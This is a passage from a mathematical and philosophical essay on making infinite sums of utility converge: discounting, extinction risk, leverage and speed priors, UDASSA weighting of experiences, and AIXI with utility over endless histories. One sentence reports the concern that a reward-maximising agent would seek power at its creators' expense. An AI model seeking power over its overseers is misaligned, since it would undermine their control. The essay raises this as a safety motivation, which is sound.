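where $x_t$ is consumption in period t and the discount factor ρ lies between 0 and 1. The condition about removing a period makes each weight the same multiple of the one before. If ρ were 1 or more, a constant positive utility would have an infinite total.

Koopmans's postulates imply that utility in each period must be bounded, which he didn't foresee. If it weren't, some plan would give at least $1/\rho^{t-1}$ units of utility in each period t, where $\rho$ is the discount factor. Every discounted term would then be at least 1, and the total would be infinite, although Koopmans required a ranking of all plans. Bleichrodt and colleagues solve this by admitting only plans whose distant future matters little. If a plan is better than some constant level of consumption, it must remain better when we replace everything after a sufficiently late date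 with that constant level.

Growth can violate this condition at quite ordinary rates. Suppose that utility starts at 1 and grows by 5 per cent a year, and that the discount factor is 0.97. Each discounted term is then

$$0.97\times1.05=1.0185$$

times the previous one. The terms grow by 1.85 per cent a year instead of shrinking. After a century they are more than six times their starting size, and the total has no limit. For growth at 5 per cent, the discount factor has to be below 1/1.05, or about 0.952. A factor of 0.95 gives a total of 400 units.

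Whether the discounted total is finite depends on how fast utility grows, which may be slower than consumption. If consumption grows by 5 per cent per period and utility is its square root, utility grows by only about 2.5 per cent. With a discount factor of 0.97, each period's discounted utility is then about 0.994 times the previous period's, and the total is finite, at about 165 units.

No fixed discount factor ρ gives every computable stream a finite total, because some streams grow faster than any exponential. Discounting also has no effect on enormous prizes in the first period, so it can't by itself make expectations converge under a universal prior. But if the utility of each period lies between 0 and M, the discounted total can't exceed M/(1 − ρ). Utility over whole futures is then bounded, and every expectation exists.

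### A dictatorship of the present

Combining bounded utility with discounting leaves the distant future with very little influence. Chichilnisky (1996), in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, calls a rule a dictatorship of the present if, whenever it ranks one stream above another, there is a date after which no change to either stream could reverse the ranking.

Every discounted sum of bounded utilities meets this condition. Suppose that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that the discount factor is 0.97, and that one plan leads another by 1 discounted unit over the first 116 years. All later years together have a weight of

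$$\frac{0.97^{116}}{0.03}\approx0.97$$

The plan with the early lead therefore ranks higher even if it gives every later generation a utility of 0 and the other plan gives them all a utility of 1. A discount factor closer to 1 only delays the point after which later generations cannot change the ranking.

The charge of dictatorship depends on utilities being bounded. If they could be arbitrarily large, a sufficiently good future could reverse any early lead, but the sums would no longer always converge. The date after which the lead is safe also depends on the two streams being compared, so there is no single date after which nothing ever counts. Ng (2003), in *Appropriate discounting of future utilities need not be the dictatorship*, disputes the charge. Whether or not we call it dictatorship, an endless loss that begins late enough counts for less than a finite gain.

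Chichilnisky illustrates the effect with a discount rate of 5 per cent. She says that the world's output 200 years from now has a present value of a few hundred thousand dollars, so preventing the earth's destruction would be worth about as much as an apartment. That figure is too low. Discounting at 5 per cent for 200 years divides a sum by about 17,300, so an annual output of \$25 trillion, roughly the world's in the early 1990s, has a present value of \$1.4 billion. The output would have to be about 370 years away for its present value to fall to the price of an apartment. Still, \$1.4 billion is very little for a year of the world's output.

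Her own proposal adds to the discounted sum a second term that depends only on the distant future, such as the long-run average, so that neither the present nor the future alone determines the ranking. *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions* offers another class of rules that satisfy her axioms within Koopmans's general framework.

Adding the long-run average to the discounted sum can leave an agent without a best act. Suppose that a society enjoys 0.6 units of utility a year. At any time, it can start a reform that lowers utility to 0 for ten years and then raises it to 1 forever. With a discount factor of 0.5, the reform lowers the discounted sum, and each year of delay halves this loss. The long-run average is 1 if the reform ever happens and 0.6 if it never does. Every starting date is therefore worse than the next one. Never starting isn't best either, because the two parts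 then add up to 1.8, while starting after two years gives about 1.9.

### An unknown risk of extinction

Many people who reject discounting for its own sake still give the future less weight because it may not happen. A known, constant risk of extinction works like a discount factor, because the probability that civilisation survives t years falls exponentially with t. With an annual risk of 0.5 per cent, civilisation lasts 200 years on average.

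Uncertainty about the risk removes this protection, as in Ord's earlier example where every annual risk h between 0 and some maximum K is equally likely. If we treat time as continuous, the probability of surviving for t years at a known risk h is $e^{-ht}$. Averaging over the possible values of h gives

$$\frac1K\int_0^K e^{-ht}\,dh=\frac{1-e^{-Kt}}{Kt}$$

For large t this is about 1/(Kt), which shrinks far more slowly than an exponential. With a maximum of 1 per cent a year, the probabilities are:

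| Years from now | Survival if the risk is known to be 0.5% | Survival if the risk is unknown, from 0 to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 10% |
| 10,000 | $2\times10^{-20}$% | 1% |

The expected length of the future is the sum of the survival probabilities over all years. In the last column, the years from 1,000 to 10,000 add about 230 years to it. The years from 10,000 to 100,000 add another 230, as does each tenfold span after that, so the expected length is infinite. The longer civilisation lasts, the more likely it is that the risk was low all along. The effective discount rate therefore falls towards zero, and after 10,000 years it is about 0.01 per cent.

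This result depends on the probabilities given to very small risks. If the probability density of the annual risk h is proportional to h, so that it vanishes at zero, and the maximum risk is 1 per cent, the expected length of the future is 200 years. But a universal prior gives some positive probability to a risk of exactly zero, which is enough to make the expectation infinite. If utility grows by 5 per cent a year, any positive probability that the annual risk is below about 4.76 per cent makes the expected total diverge.

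### Making high stakes improbable

An agent can also keep its utility function and change its prior. A leverage penalty lowers a hypothesis's prior probability as the utility at stake rises. In the comments on Christiano's follow-up post, one reader proposed a version for agents that choose policies. It compares the highest and lowest expected utility that any policy could achieve if the hypothesis were true. The wider the gap between the two, the more it reduces the hypothesis's usual weight. It also has to exclude most hypotheses under which either value diverges. The reader was sceptical that this would be useful.

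Suppose, for example, we divide each hypothesis's weight w by 1 + D, where switching policies changes the utility by at most D under that hypothesis. Each hypothesis then contributes less than w to the expected difference, which converges because the weights have a finite total. Multiplying each weight by $e^{-D}$ would also work, but would make high-stakes hypotheses much harder to believe. If a hypothesis puts $10^{100}$ units at stake, dividing by 1 + D requires extra evidence equivalent to correctly predicting about 332 coin flips, compared with about $1.4\times10^{100}$ flips for the exponential penalty.

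By de Blanc's theorem, no penalty can make expected utility converge for a computable, unbounded utility function if the prior still has a positive, computable lower bound on the probability of each computable hypothesis that fits the record. A hypothesis could still compute its own lower bound and then produce an outcome valuable enough to outweigh it. A penalty that works must therefore leave the prior without such a bound, even if we only need the expected difference in utility between policies to converge.

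The agent also has trouble approximating the penalised weights. As it runs a hypothesis longer, it may discover that more is at stake, so an estimate of the hypothesis's weight can fall as well as rise.

A penalty based on utility also faces a philosophical objection, because it makes an agent's probabilities depend on her values. Suppose two cosmologists have the same evidence, but only one thinks simulated lives matter. The penalty would make a universe full of simulations less probable for the one who cares about them. If a moral argument then changed her mind, she would have to revise her cosmology without learning anything about the universe. On the usual view, probabilities represent what the evidence supports, and how much an agent cares about a possibility is no evidence against it.

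A penalty based on position avoids this objection. If one person's decision determines the fate of N others, only one of these N + 1 people is in that position. Someone who knows only that they are one of the N + 1 should therefore assign a probability of 1/(N + 1) to being the decider. The expected number of people they affect is then less than one. This reasoning depends on the number of people, not their value, so the two cosmologists could agree about it.

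Christiano replies that such a penalty may make sense for an agent's influence, but not for the value of whole worlds. If there could be a world in which one decision affects N people, there could be one in which N people live ordinary lives and each eat a sandwich. Nobody in that second world has an unusual position, so the penalty doesn't apply, but the world's total value is still proportional to N. A short program can specify an enormous N, so expected value diverges as before. If the N people think alike, their choices are correlated, so even a decision about lunch has enormous stakes.

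### Penalising long computations

A prior that penalises running time can deal with the sandwich world without referring to anyone's values. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first such prior, the speed prior, in 2002. In a simple version, a program of length l that takes t steps to produce an outcome gets a weight of $2^{-l}/t$. Simulating N people takes at least N steps, so the weight of a world falls at least in proportion to its population.

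It makes expected utility converge if utility never exceeds some constant C times the number of steps needed to produce the outcome. Each program then contributes at most

$$\frac{2^{-l}}{t}\times Ct=C\,2^{-l}$$

and by Kraft's inequality these contributions total at most C. An agent that values only experiences meets this condition if every experience takes at least one step to compute and none is worth more than C.

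The condition leaves little room for faster growth. Suppose that program n runs for about n steps and produces $n\log_2 n$ units of utility. After we divide by the running time, it contributes at least a constant times $1/(n\log_2 n)$, and the sum of these contributions diverges.

An agent fares much worse if it values something that a program can write down without simulating. Suppose the outcome is a bank balance in binary and utility equals the balance. A program can print a 1 followed by m zeros in about m steps, and its code needs about $\log_2 m + 2\log_2\log_2 m$ bits plus a constant, so its weight is at least a constant times $1/(m\log_2 m)^2$. Since the balance is $2^m$, the expected utility diverges.

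Even where the speed prior works, it commits the agent to a substantive belief about the world. A universe with a million times as many inhabitants gets about a millionth of the weight, only because it takes longer to simulate. If our universe is very large, the agent starts out strongly biased against the truth. The penalty also depends on the kind of computer. A computation that takes t steps on a machine with several memory tapes can take roughly t² steps on a machine with one. A utility proportional to t² would then satisfy the condition on the slower machine and violate it on the faster one.

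## Weighting experiences by algorithmic probability

UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption", gives each universe a weight that depends on the length of its program and divides this weight among the experiences inside. It has no penalty on running time, which would make a large universe less probable than a small one. The universal distribution assigns algorithmic probabilities, and the assumption is that we should regard our present experience as a random draw from all experiences with these probabilities. People have mostly used UDASSA to work out what to expect, but the same weights can give an infinite population a finite total value.

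### From Dai's mailing list to Christiano

In *ANNOUNCE* (1998), the computer engineer Wei Dai invited people to join a mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist. Five months later, in *possibilities for I and Q* (1998), he listed several ways of assigning probabilities to "observer-instants", or observer-moments, which are momentary experiences treated as patterns of information.

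Two of Dai's options start from a prior over worlds. One gives every observer-moment the whole prior of its world, so worlds with enormous populations get most of the weight. The other divides each world's prior equally among its observer-moments. Neither works for a world with infinitely many observer-moments. His first option, which later became UDASSA, gives each observer-moment its own algorithmic probability, which is defined however many others there are.

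Schmidhuber had similar interests, and his *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) assumed that the history of our universe is a random draw from a probability distribution that has a formal description. According to the web page *Summary of UDASSA*, the cryptographer Hal Finney took ideas from both of them and from the physicist Max Tegmark. The page has nearly the same text as Finney's best-known statement of the view, *UD + ASSA* (2005), where he put the principle this way: "You are more likely to be a high measure information object." The "measure" of an object is its algorithmic probability.

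Christiano arrived at the idea independently in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, a post from April 2011, then added a note saying Dai had thought of it first. According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Dai told him in the comments that he had since abandoned it. Nine days later Christiano defended it anyway. He admitted it had serious shortcomings but said he would not feel comfortable making a real decision with any other framework he knew.

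### How a program finds an experience

A program can output an experience by storing a complete description of it. If the description takes a billion bits, this program contributes a weight of only about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. Finney suspected that most of the weight of experiences like ours comes from much shorter programs, which work in two stages:

1. Specify a world by its physical laws and starting conditions, and simulate it.
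2. Specify a location in that world, and read off the experience found there.

Suppose the laws take 10,000 bits, the routine for reading an experience out of a brain takes 100,000, and the location takes a few hundred. The weight is then around $2^{-110{,}300}$, which is tiny but far larger than the weight of the program that stores everything.

The cost of a location grows slowly with the size of the world. To pick out one place among $10^{80}$, we need

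$$\log_2 10^{80} = 80\log_2 10 \approx 265.8$$

so 266 bits are enough. This assumes that the machine knows how many bits to read. If it doesn't, the self-delimiting code from the first section takes 282 bits.

Random events also make an address longer. After a coin toss, the version of a person who saw heads and the version who saw tails each need one extra bit in their address to record the result, so the two get equal weight. An experience that occurs at two equally simple locations in a world has twice the weight, because two programs of the same length output it.

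The total weight stays finite even in an infinite world. Suppose the world's program is L bits long. The location programs that follow it are self-delimiting, so by Kraft's inequality their weights sum to at most 1. The moments in that world therefore have a total weight of at most $2^{-L}$, whether it contains one observer or infinitely many.

### A finite total for infinitely many people

To turn these weights into an ethical theory, we multiply the value of each moment by its weight and add up the results:

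$$V=\sum_x m(x)\,u(x)$$

Here m(x) is algorithmic probability and u(x) is the value of a moment. If the sum is to compare acts, x must stand for an address, a place in some world where a moment can occur, because acts can change what happens at an address. If x stood for the experience itself, neither m(x) nor u(x) would depend on what anyone did, and every act would have the same total.

If the value of every moment lies between −B and B, the weighted sum converges absolutely because the weights total at most 1, as with an expectation of bounded utility. The sum also lies between −B and B, however many moments there are. Even if a stranger offers to create 3↑↑↑3 happy moments, those moments can't be worth more than B in total, because their combined weight can't exceed 1.

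Without the bound, the total can diverge. If intensity is computable and has no upper limit, short programs can specify extremely intense experiences, just as they specify the extreme hypotheses behind de Blanc's theorem. Carlsmith, who discusses the theory under the name "simplicity-weighted utilitarianism", points out that we can also fill the addresses with values that grow as fast as the weights shrink. Each address then contributes the same amount, and the total is infinite. Doubling every value leaves the total infinite, so the theory no longer counts an improvement for everyone as better.

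A defender can reply that the pleasure in a single moment is limited, even if a life can be arbitrarily long, or that more intense experiences may always be harder to specify. Carlsmith considers this a way of dodging the hypothetical case. The second reply also fails if intensity is computable and unbounded, because there are still short programs that specify extremely intense experiences. So the defender needs a real limit on the value of a moment, which is an empirical and philosophical claim about experience that doesn't follow from the mathematics.

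### Why strong Pareto holds and anonymity fails

If values are bounded, the weighted total satisfies strong Pareto. Every address has positive weight, so making one moment better and none worse raises the total by that moment's weight times the improvement.

Finite anonymity fails because some addresses weigh more than others. Suppose an endless corridor has one person in each room, and each room has weight $2^{-\text{length}}$, where length is the length of the self-delimiting code for the room's number. The rooms are numbered from 2 because the code starts there.

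| Rooms | People | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 4 to 15 | 12 | 1/4 |
| 16 to 255 | 240 | 1/8 |
| 256 to 65,535 | 65,280 | 1/16 |

Room 2 has a weight of 1/4 and room 1,000 has a weight of 1/65,536. If a happy person in room 1,000 swaps places with an unhappy person in room 2, the happiness counts 16,384 times as much, although nobody feels any different. Weighting by algorithmic probability has the same effect, though the numbers differ. Carlsmith notes that, under the theory, such moves would be worth a sacrifice even if only a handful of people existed.

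He also objects that a finite group can outweigh an infinite one. Suppose the people in rooms 2, 3 and 4 are at +1 and everyone else is at −1. The happy rooms have a combined weight of 17/32 and the others 15/32, so the weighted sum is 1/16, and three happy people outweigh infinitely many who suffer just as intensely. Carlsmith's own example halves a room's weight for every extra binary digit in its number. Those weights add up to infinity, since each extra digit also doubles how many numbers there are, but the objection applies to any weights with a finite total, because some finite group always has more than half of that total. Flatter weights only make that group larger.

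### Approximating the total

Running all programs in parallel approximates every m(x) from below. If u is computable and never negative, we can multiply each weight found so far by u(x) and add the products. This sum never falls as the programs run, and it approaches V, so V is lower semicomputable even if it is infinite.

If moments can be bad as well as good and their values are bounded, we can sum the gains and losses separately in the same way. Each sum rises to a finite limit, so their difference converges to V, though it may go up or down on the way. This makes V limit computable. We can't do better in general, because if every moment is worth −1, V is minus the probability that a random program halts, and no computation can approach this number from below.

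When two acts have different totals, the estimates eventually settle into the right order, and an agent can sometimes tell that they have. Suppose values lie between −1 and 1 and the programs that have halted so far have a combined weight of M. The remaining programs weigh at most 1 − M, so they can change the difference between the acts by at most 2(1 − M). If one act's estimate leads the other's by more than this, the order is final. But M can never exceed the probability of halting. If 40 per cent of random programs run forever, 2(1 − M) never falls below 0.8, and this test can't confirm a smaller lead unless the agent can prove that particular programs won't halt.

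### Remote places keep their weight

An agent using ordinary discounting can calculate a date after which nothing matters by more than a chosen margin, but one using algorithmic weights can't, because a remote position may have a short description and therefore a large weight.

Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. We can describe position f(k) + 1 by a program for f, an instruction to add one, and a name for k. Its complexity is therefore at most K(k) + C, where C depends on f but not on k. This single position already gives

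$$\sum_{n>f(k)}2^{-K(n)}\ \ge\ 2^{-C}\,2^{-K(k)}$$

Take k = 1,000, whose name has 16 bits, and let f(1,000) be a tower of 1,000s that is 1,000 levels high. If the code for f takes 100 bits, the positions beyond that tower still have a combined weight of at least $2^{-116}$.

No program can return, for every k, a cut-off beyond which all positions together weigh less than $2^{-k}$. If such a program were 100 bits long, the positions beyond its cut-off for k = 1,000 would weigh at least $2^{-116}$, far more than $2^{-1000}$. A longer program would still fail at a large enough k.

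A distant moment can even get far more weight than most earlier ones. More than 99.8 per cent of the numbers up to $10^{30}$ have no description shorter than 90 bits, because there are too few short programs. If $10^{100}$ has a description of 60 bits, the moment at position $10^{100}$ gets more than a billion times the weight of nearly every moment up to $10^{30}$.

Suppose an agent can make everyone in the corridor happy except one person, and must choose which room to leave out. It has no best choice, because every room has positive weight and some other room always weighs less. Nor can any program, given k, reliably name a room that weighs less than $2^{-k}$. That room would have a description only slightly longer than the description of k, so for large k it would weigh too much. But the agent can almost certainly find a room with very low weight by flipping coins. At most $2^{900}$ rooms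 can weigh $2^{-900}$ or more, so if the agent picks uniformly at random from $2^{1000}$ rooms, the chance of picking one of these heavier rooms is at most $2^{-100}$.

The weight UDASSA gives to remote experiences also weakens one of its claimed benefits. On some cosmological models, the universe ends in a thin soup of particles that lasts forever. Occasionally, particles form a working brain by chance, known as a Boltzmann brain. Since this happens infinitely often, counting observers suggests that we are almost certainly Boltzmann brains. In a 2026 essay on LessWrong, David Matolcsi argued that UDASSA avoids this conclusion because it takes an enormous number of bits to specify when such a brain appears. But a reader pointed out that a program can first locate an ordinary person and then search the soup for the first exact copy, which adds only a fixed number of bits. Matolcsi accepted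 the correction and suggested that the copies might have a weight of about $2^{-20}$, small enough to ignore in practice. *Law without law*, a 2020 physics paper that also starts from observers' states and algorithmic information theory, also claims to dissolve the Boltzmann brain problem.

### One measure for expectation and concern

The best argument for weighting people this way comes from quantum mechanics. On the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of the universe. Each branch has a weight, the square of a quantity called its amplitude, and physicists use these weights as probabilities. It seems natural for someone who accepts this picture and cares about people in other branches to use the same weights to decide how much each branch matters. Otherwise a one-in-a-trillion accident would be as serious as a likely one, since both happen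 to people in some branch.

In an exchange with Dai, Bostrom agreed that a branch's weight plausibly determines both how likely we are to find ourselves there and how much its inhabitants' welfare matters. UDASSA extends the idea to locations in space and time. The bits that select a branch and the bits that select a planet are parts of the same address, so it would be odd if only the branch bits affected someone's importance.

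Laboratory results confirm the branch weights every day, because the observed frequencies match them, but evidence for the location weights is much thinner. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, drew some predictions from the location weights, such as that the universe should not be much bigger than humans need in order to exist. He also saw a problem with many worlds itself. If n quantum events each have two equally weighted results, specifying a branch takes n bits, which leaves any particular experience with almost no weight.

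The total weight of the branches stays the same, since there are $2^n$ of them and $2^n\times2^{-n}=1$. But a universe whose "random" events come from a short deterministic formula would give its observers much shorter addresses, so Finney concluded that UDASSA favours such a universe.

Bostrom had a different worry about using one measure for both expectations and moral weight. If a small world contains two similar observers, each should assign probability 1/2 to being either one, yet each surely has a moral weight of 1. A supporter of UDASSA can answer by using the original weights for the ethical total and dividing them by their sum only when forming expectations. Two equally simple observers, each with weight m, then count twice as much together as one would alone, and each still gets a probability of 1/2.

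Christiano gives the example of a computer two atoms thick that simulates a person and is then split into two computers, each one atom thick, that run the same simulation. If the split doubled the number of people who count, we would have to say exactly when the second person appeared. Under UDASSA, the split changes nothing, because a program could already find the experience in either layer. The drawback is that a person on a thick computer counts for more than a person on a thin one.

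Dai asked whether anyone could accept this. Suppose a simulated person must choose between moving from a two-atom computer to a one-atom computer and flipping a coin to decide whether the simulation shuts down. Both options halve the person's expected weight, so they are equally good under UDASSA, even though the person would never notice the move.

Another reader suggested that the shortest program might find the computer at an early time and then follow it as it changes, instead of giving the coordinates of an atom. Making the computer thinner would then hardly affect the length of the address. Only a real split would require extra bits, to specify which half to follow, and the two halves would share the original weight.

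This answer deals with Dai's case, but it shows how little we know about the weights. Carlsmith complains that supporters tend to assume whichever way of locating people gives the results they want. Nobody knows the shortest program that outputs a human experience. It might describe atoms, computations or nearby landmarks, and it might not have separate parts for the world and the location. In his view, using UDASSA in practice means guessing wildly at what the theory implies.

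### Can a short address make someone matter more?

Carlsmith doubts that the weights would be morally relevant even if we knew them. The people in the corridor are equally real and their suffering feels the same. Caring less about someone because it takes more bits to write their room number seems to him a strange kind of prejudice, no better than caring less about people with red hats. He imagines apologising to a man for giving a lollipop to someone in a lower-numbered room instead of saving the man's arm.

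In reply to Carlsmith's essay about infinite ethics, a commenter argues that we should care about the total weight of good and bad experience, not the number of people. The commenter's example is a coin flipped until it lands tails. Suppose we can choose whether a person suffers if this takes more than 100 flips or if it takes fewer than 100. The first option is obviously better, since the chance of more than 100 flips is only $2^{-100}$. Yet there are infinitely many ways for the game to last longer than 100 flips and only 99 ways for it to end sooner, so if we counted outcomes instead of weighting them by probability, we would choose almost certain suffering. The commenter thinks that counting people makes the same mistake. It also requires deciding where one person ends and another begins, just as counting outcomes depends on how finely we divide them.

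The argument shows that an infinite number of cases need not matter more than a finite number. But only one result of the coin flips occurs, so the weights are the probabilities of each result being the real one, whereas all the people in the corridor exist. The commenter's analogy is more convincing for quantum branches, where every result occurs and we still use weights, but those weights come from the physics. To apply the analogy to the corridor, we have to assume that short addresses give people more experience, or experience that counts more, which Carlsmith denies.

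His objection also raises a difficulty. If all the people in the corridor have the same positive weight, the weights add up to infinity, which is the problem UDASSA was meant to solve. Anyone who wants a finite weighted total has to favour some people over others for reasons unrelated to their lives. Weighting by description length does this too, but at least its rule doesn't name particular people to favour.

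### Why Dai gave up the view

Dai's first reason concerns choice. In *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (2007), he imagines that a mad scientist has uploaded him to a computer. The scientist rolls a ten-sided die and asks him to guess whether it landed on 0. A correct guess will earn financial support for his family. If the die lands on 0, the scientist makes 90 extra copies of him before he answers.

Across the ten possible results, there are 100 copies of Dai, and 91 of them are in the world where the die landed on 0. Under UDASSA, he should be 91 per cent confident that the die landed on 0. But the copies all give the same answer, and answering "no" helps his family in nine results out of ten. Dai would answer "no" and ignore how many copies of himself there are.

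Finney replied that the 91 per cent could still be correct. He argued that if the copies lived separate lives for a few days, most people would agree that they were probably in the larger group, yet would still answer "no" for the sake of the family. Dai asked why we should bother with a probability that we then ignore. When he later reposted the argument under the title *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, one reader questioned the 91 per cent, because specifying one of 90 copies takes about 6.5 extra bits. The copies might therefore share the original weight instead of multiplying it, which would keep the probability of a 0 at 10 per cent.

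This disagreement doesn't affect the ethical total. The scientist copies Dai but not his family, so the family's moments have the same weight for every result of the die. Adding up their welfare favours "no" by nine to one, whatever the copies believe. Dai himself moved towards this view. He argued that we should choose according to the weight of the outcomes our choice affects, and that we can treat those weights as a measure of how much we care about the outcomes.

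The weights are much less helpful for deciding what to anticipate. Suppose someone makes a copy of Dai at noon, and a copy of that copy at one o'clock. Before noon, Dai could expect to end up as the original with probability 1/2, because each copying is an even chance, or 1/3, because there will be three people at the end. UDASSA weights each momentary experience but doesn't link one moment to the next, so it doesn't determine which probability he should use.

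Carlsmith adds a case in which expectation and policy conflict. A person wakes once in room 1 and once in room 2, without remembering any other waking, and the first waking has three times the weight of the second. A bet that wins \$30 in room 1 and loses \$70 in room 2 has an expected value of

$$0.75\times30-0.25\times70=5$$

dollars. If the person accepts it each time, the two wakings lose \$40 between them. The ethical total also recommends the bet if each waking spends its own money before the next begins. It rejects the bet if the money goes into a shared account, because then the loss falls on the same later moments.

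Dai's second reason concerns the universal distribution. In *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, Dai (2007) objects that nothing singles out one universal machine, and that computable structures are only a small part of mathematics. If our world contained a device that could solve the halting problem, no program could simulate our world, so it would have a weight of zero. As an ethical theory, UDASSA would then attach no importance to anything that happened in it, even if everyone were being tortured. Dai worried that someone might build an AI with this prior, because the AI could never accept that an uncomputable phenomenon exists, whatever it observed.

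Finney conceded that we should not base everything on the universal distribution unless we are absolutely certain that such devices are impossible. Dai tried a richer measure, which weights mathematical sets by the length of their descriptions in a formal set theory. But this requires choosing a set theory, and the measure still leaves out anything the theory can't describe. The weights are also no longer lower semicomputable if they depend on mathematical facts that no program can confirm.

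Some other objections to UDASSA don't apply if we use it only to evaluate outcomes. Finney noticed that the number 3 has a very short description, so his principle seems to imply that we should expect to be the number 3. Carlsmith similarly wonders why he isn't a quark. This isn't a problem for the ethical total, because numbers and quarks have zero value and add nothing to it.

### Acts that change the weights

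So far, acts have changed what happens at the addresses but left their weights the same. Matolcsi's essay develops two examples, inspired by a comment from other readers, in which people try to change the weights.

Suppose intelligent life is common, and it takes 266 bits to pick out one civilisation's location. If that civilisation builds the largest golden obelisk in the universe, a program can locate the civilisation by searching for the obelisk. If this description takes 150 bits, the address is 116 bits shorter, and a party held around the obelisk counts about $8\times10^{34}$ times as much as it otherwise would. Almost any sacrifice elsewhere would be worth it. But every other civilisation has the same incentive, and only one obelisk can be the largest. They could spend most of their resources on a race that benefits hardly anybody. Matolcsi thinks agreements between civilisations might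 slow the race but would not stop it.

In the other example, people design an ideal world with unlimited time and resources, and include detailed scans of their brains in its program. They can't run the program because their universe is finite, and the program is so long that the ideal world has almost no weight. So they inscribe the program on every planet they can reach. A second program can now simulate their universe, find the most common long text in it, and run that text. This second program is much shorter than the brain scans, so the inscriptions give the ideal world and the happy lives in it an enormous amount of weight.

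If the weights measured how real each experience is, people could make a world more real by writing about it. Matolcsi rejects this and prefers to treat the weights as a measure of how much we care. We can then say that obelisks and inscriptions don't count. But he sees no reason why how much we care should depend on simplicity. We could instead rank universes by how dramatic they are and give the first a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on, which would also produce a finite total.

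Making exceptions to algorithmic probability is easier than replacing it, because lowering some weights can't make a convergent total diverge. But if people decide case by case which short descriptions to exclude, no program defines the weights any more, and the agent's estimates are no longer guaranteed to eventually settle on the right answer.

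## An agent that maximises utility over endless histories

An agent that can evaluate whole worlds must also choose its actions, usually while learning which world it is in. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, uses a universal prior to do both. In each cycle it takes an action and receives a percept, as in de Blanc's model of endless interaction. In AIXI, each percept consists of an observation and a numerical reward, and the next percept may depend on chance.

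AIXI considers every environment whose probabilities a computation can approach from below. It gives environment ν a prior weight of $2^{-K(\nu)}$, updates these weights by Bayes' rule as percepts arrive, and follows a policy with the highest expected value of

$$\gamma_1r_1+\gamma_2r_2+\gamma_3r_3+\dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in cycle t and the discount weights $\gamma_t$ have a finite total. Another agent may collect more reward in a particular environment. But, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, no agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior.

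If rewards lie between 0 and 1, their discounted sum is bounded and its expectation always exists, so de Blanc's theorem doesn't apply. But the agent can pursue only goals expressible as such a sum. Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum with a utility function u that assigns a number to the whole history. They are partly motivated by safety, because an agent that maximises a reward signal would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever they chose to reward.

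### The missing probability

A utility function over endless histories is difficult to apply to AIXI because some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history. No algorithm can determine which programs will keep making predictions forever, so a prior that includes all the programs that do must also include some that stop.

Let ν(x) be the probability that the history begins with x. The semimeasure loss at x is the part of this probability that remains after we subtract the probabilities of every possible next step:

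$$L_\nu(x)=\nu(x)-\sum_a\nu(xa)$$

For example, suppose a hypothesis about a sequence of bits gives probability 1/4 to each possible first bit, then treats every later bit as a fair coin flip. Half of the probability is missing at the first bit, and none goes missing afterwards.

We could interpret the loss as a chance of death, so that $L_\nu(x)$ is the probability that the history ends after x. Wyeth and Hutter show that exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and endless histories matches this interpretation. The agent then also needs a utility for every finite history. When utility is a sum of rewards, the usual choice is to count only the rewards received before death.

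Alternatively, the loss could represent ignorance. The history will continue, but the hypothesis doesn't predict how. The missing probability then belongs to continuations of x, though nothing determines how to divide it among them. Under this reading, a semimeasure represents the set of all probability distributions that give each event at least as much probability as ν does. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the loss tends to match a real chance of death.

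### The Choquet integral

On the ignorance reading, the compatible distributions may give a policy different expected utilities, so we need a rule for combining them. Wyeth and Hutter use an integral that the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in the 1950s. For a utility that is never negative, it is

$$\int_0^\infty \nu(u\ge b)\,db$$

For each level b, we take the probability that utility is at least b, and we integrate these probabilities over all levels. With an ordinary distribution, this gives the expected utility. For example, if utility is 3 with probability 1/2 and otherwise 1, the probability of reaching level b is 1 up to b = 1 and 1/2 from there to b = 3. The integral is 1 × 1 + 1/2 × 2 = 2, which is also the average of 3 and 1.

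Under ν, probability missing at x counts towards level b only if every continuation of x has a utility of at least b. The missing probability therefore contributes as much as the worst continuation would.

For bounded utility, this makes the integral equal to the lowest expected utility under any compatible distribution. No compatible distribution can have an expectation below the integral, because each gives "utility at least b" at least as much probability as ν does, for every b. We can bring the expectation as close to the integral as we like by moving all the missing probability to the worst continuations, or to nearly the worst if there is no worst one.

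If utility can be negative but never falls below −c, we can add c to it, take the integral, and subtract c from the result.

### A perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter compare two policies in an environment they call "perilous". Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2 with probability 1/2, and otherwise the environment stops before giving a reward. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

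An agent that always chooses action 1 gets a total of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always chooses action 2 receives the reward in cycle t only if the environment has survived t times, which has probability $2^{-t}$. On the death reading, the policy is worth

$$2\left(\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14+\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac18+\dots\right)=2\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac23$$

so action 1 is better.

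On the ignorance reading, rewards continue after the environment stops making predictions. If 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards, the worst continuation pays 1 in every later cycle. The possible results of always choosing action 2 are then:

| Rewards received before the predictions stop | Probability | Total if the agent dies | Total in the worst continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
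| 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 1.75 | 1.875 |

If we continue the table forever and weight the last column by the probabilities, the average is 4/3. Action 2 is now better, even under the rule's worst-case assumption.

If 0 is also a possible reward, the worst continuation gives no reward, and the value falls back to 2/3. The ranking of the two policies therefore depends on whether the list of possible rewards includes 0, which the perilous environment never gives. More generally, Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral of the discounted sum equals the usual value on the death reading when 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative.

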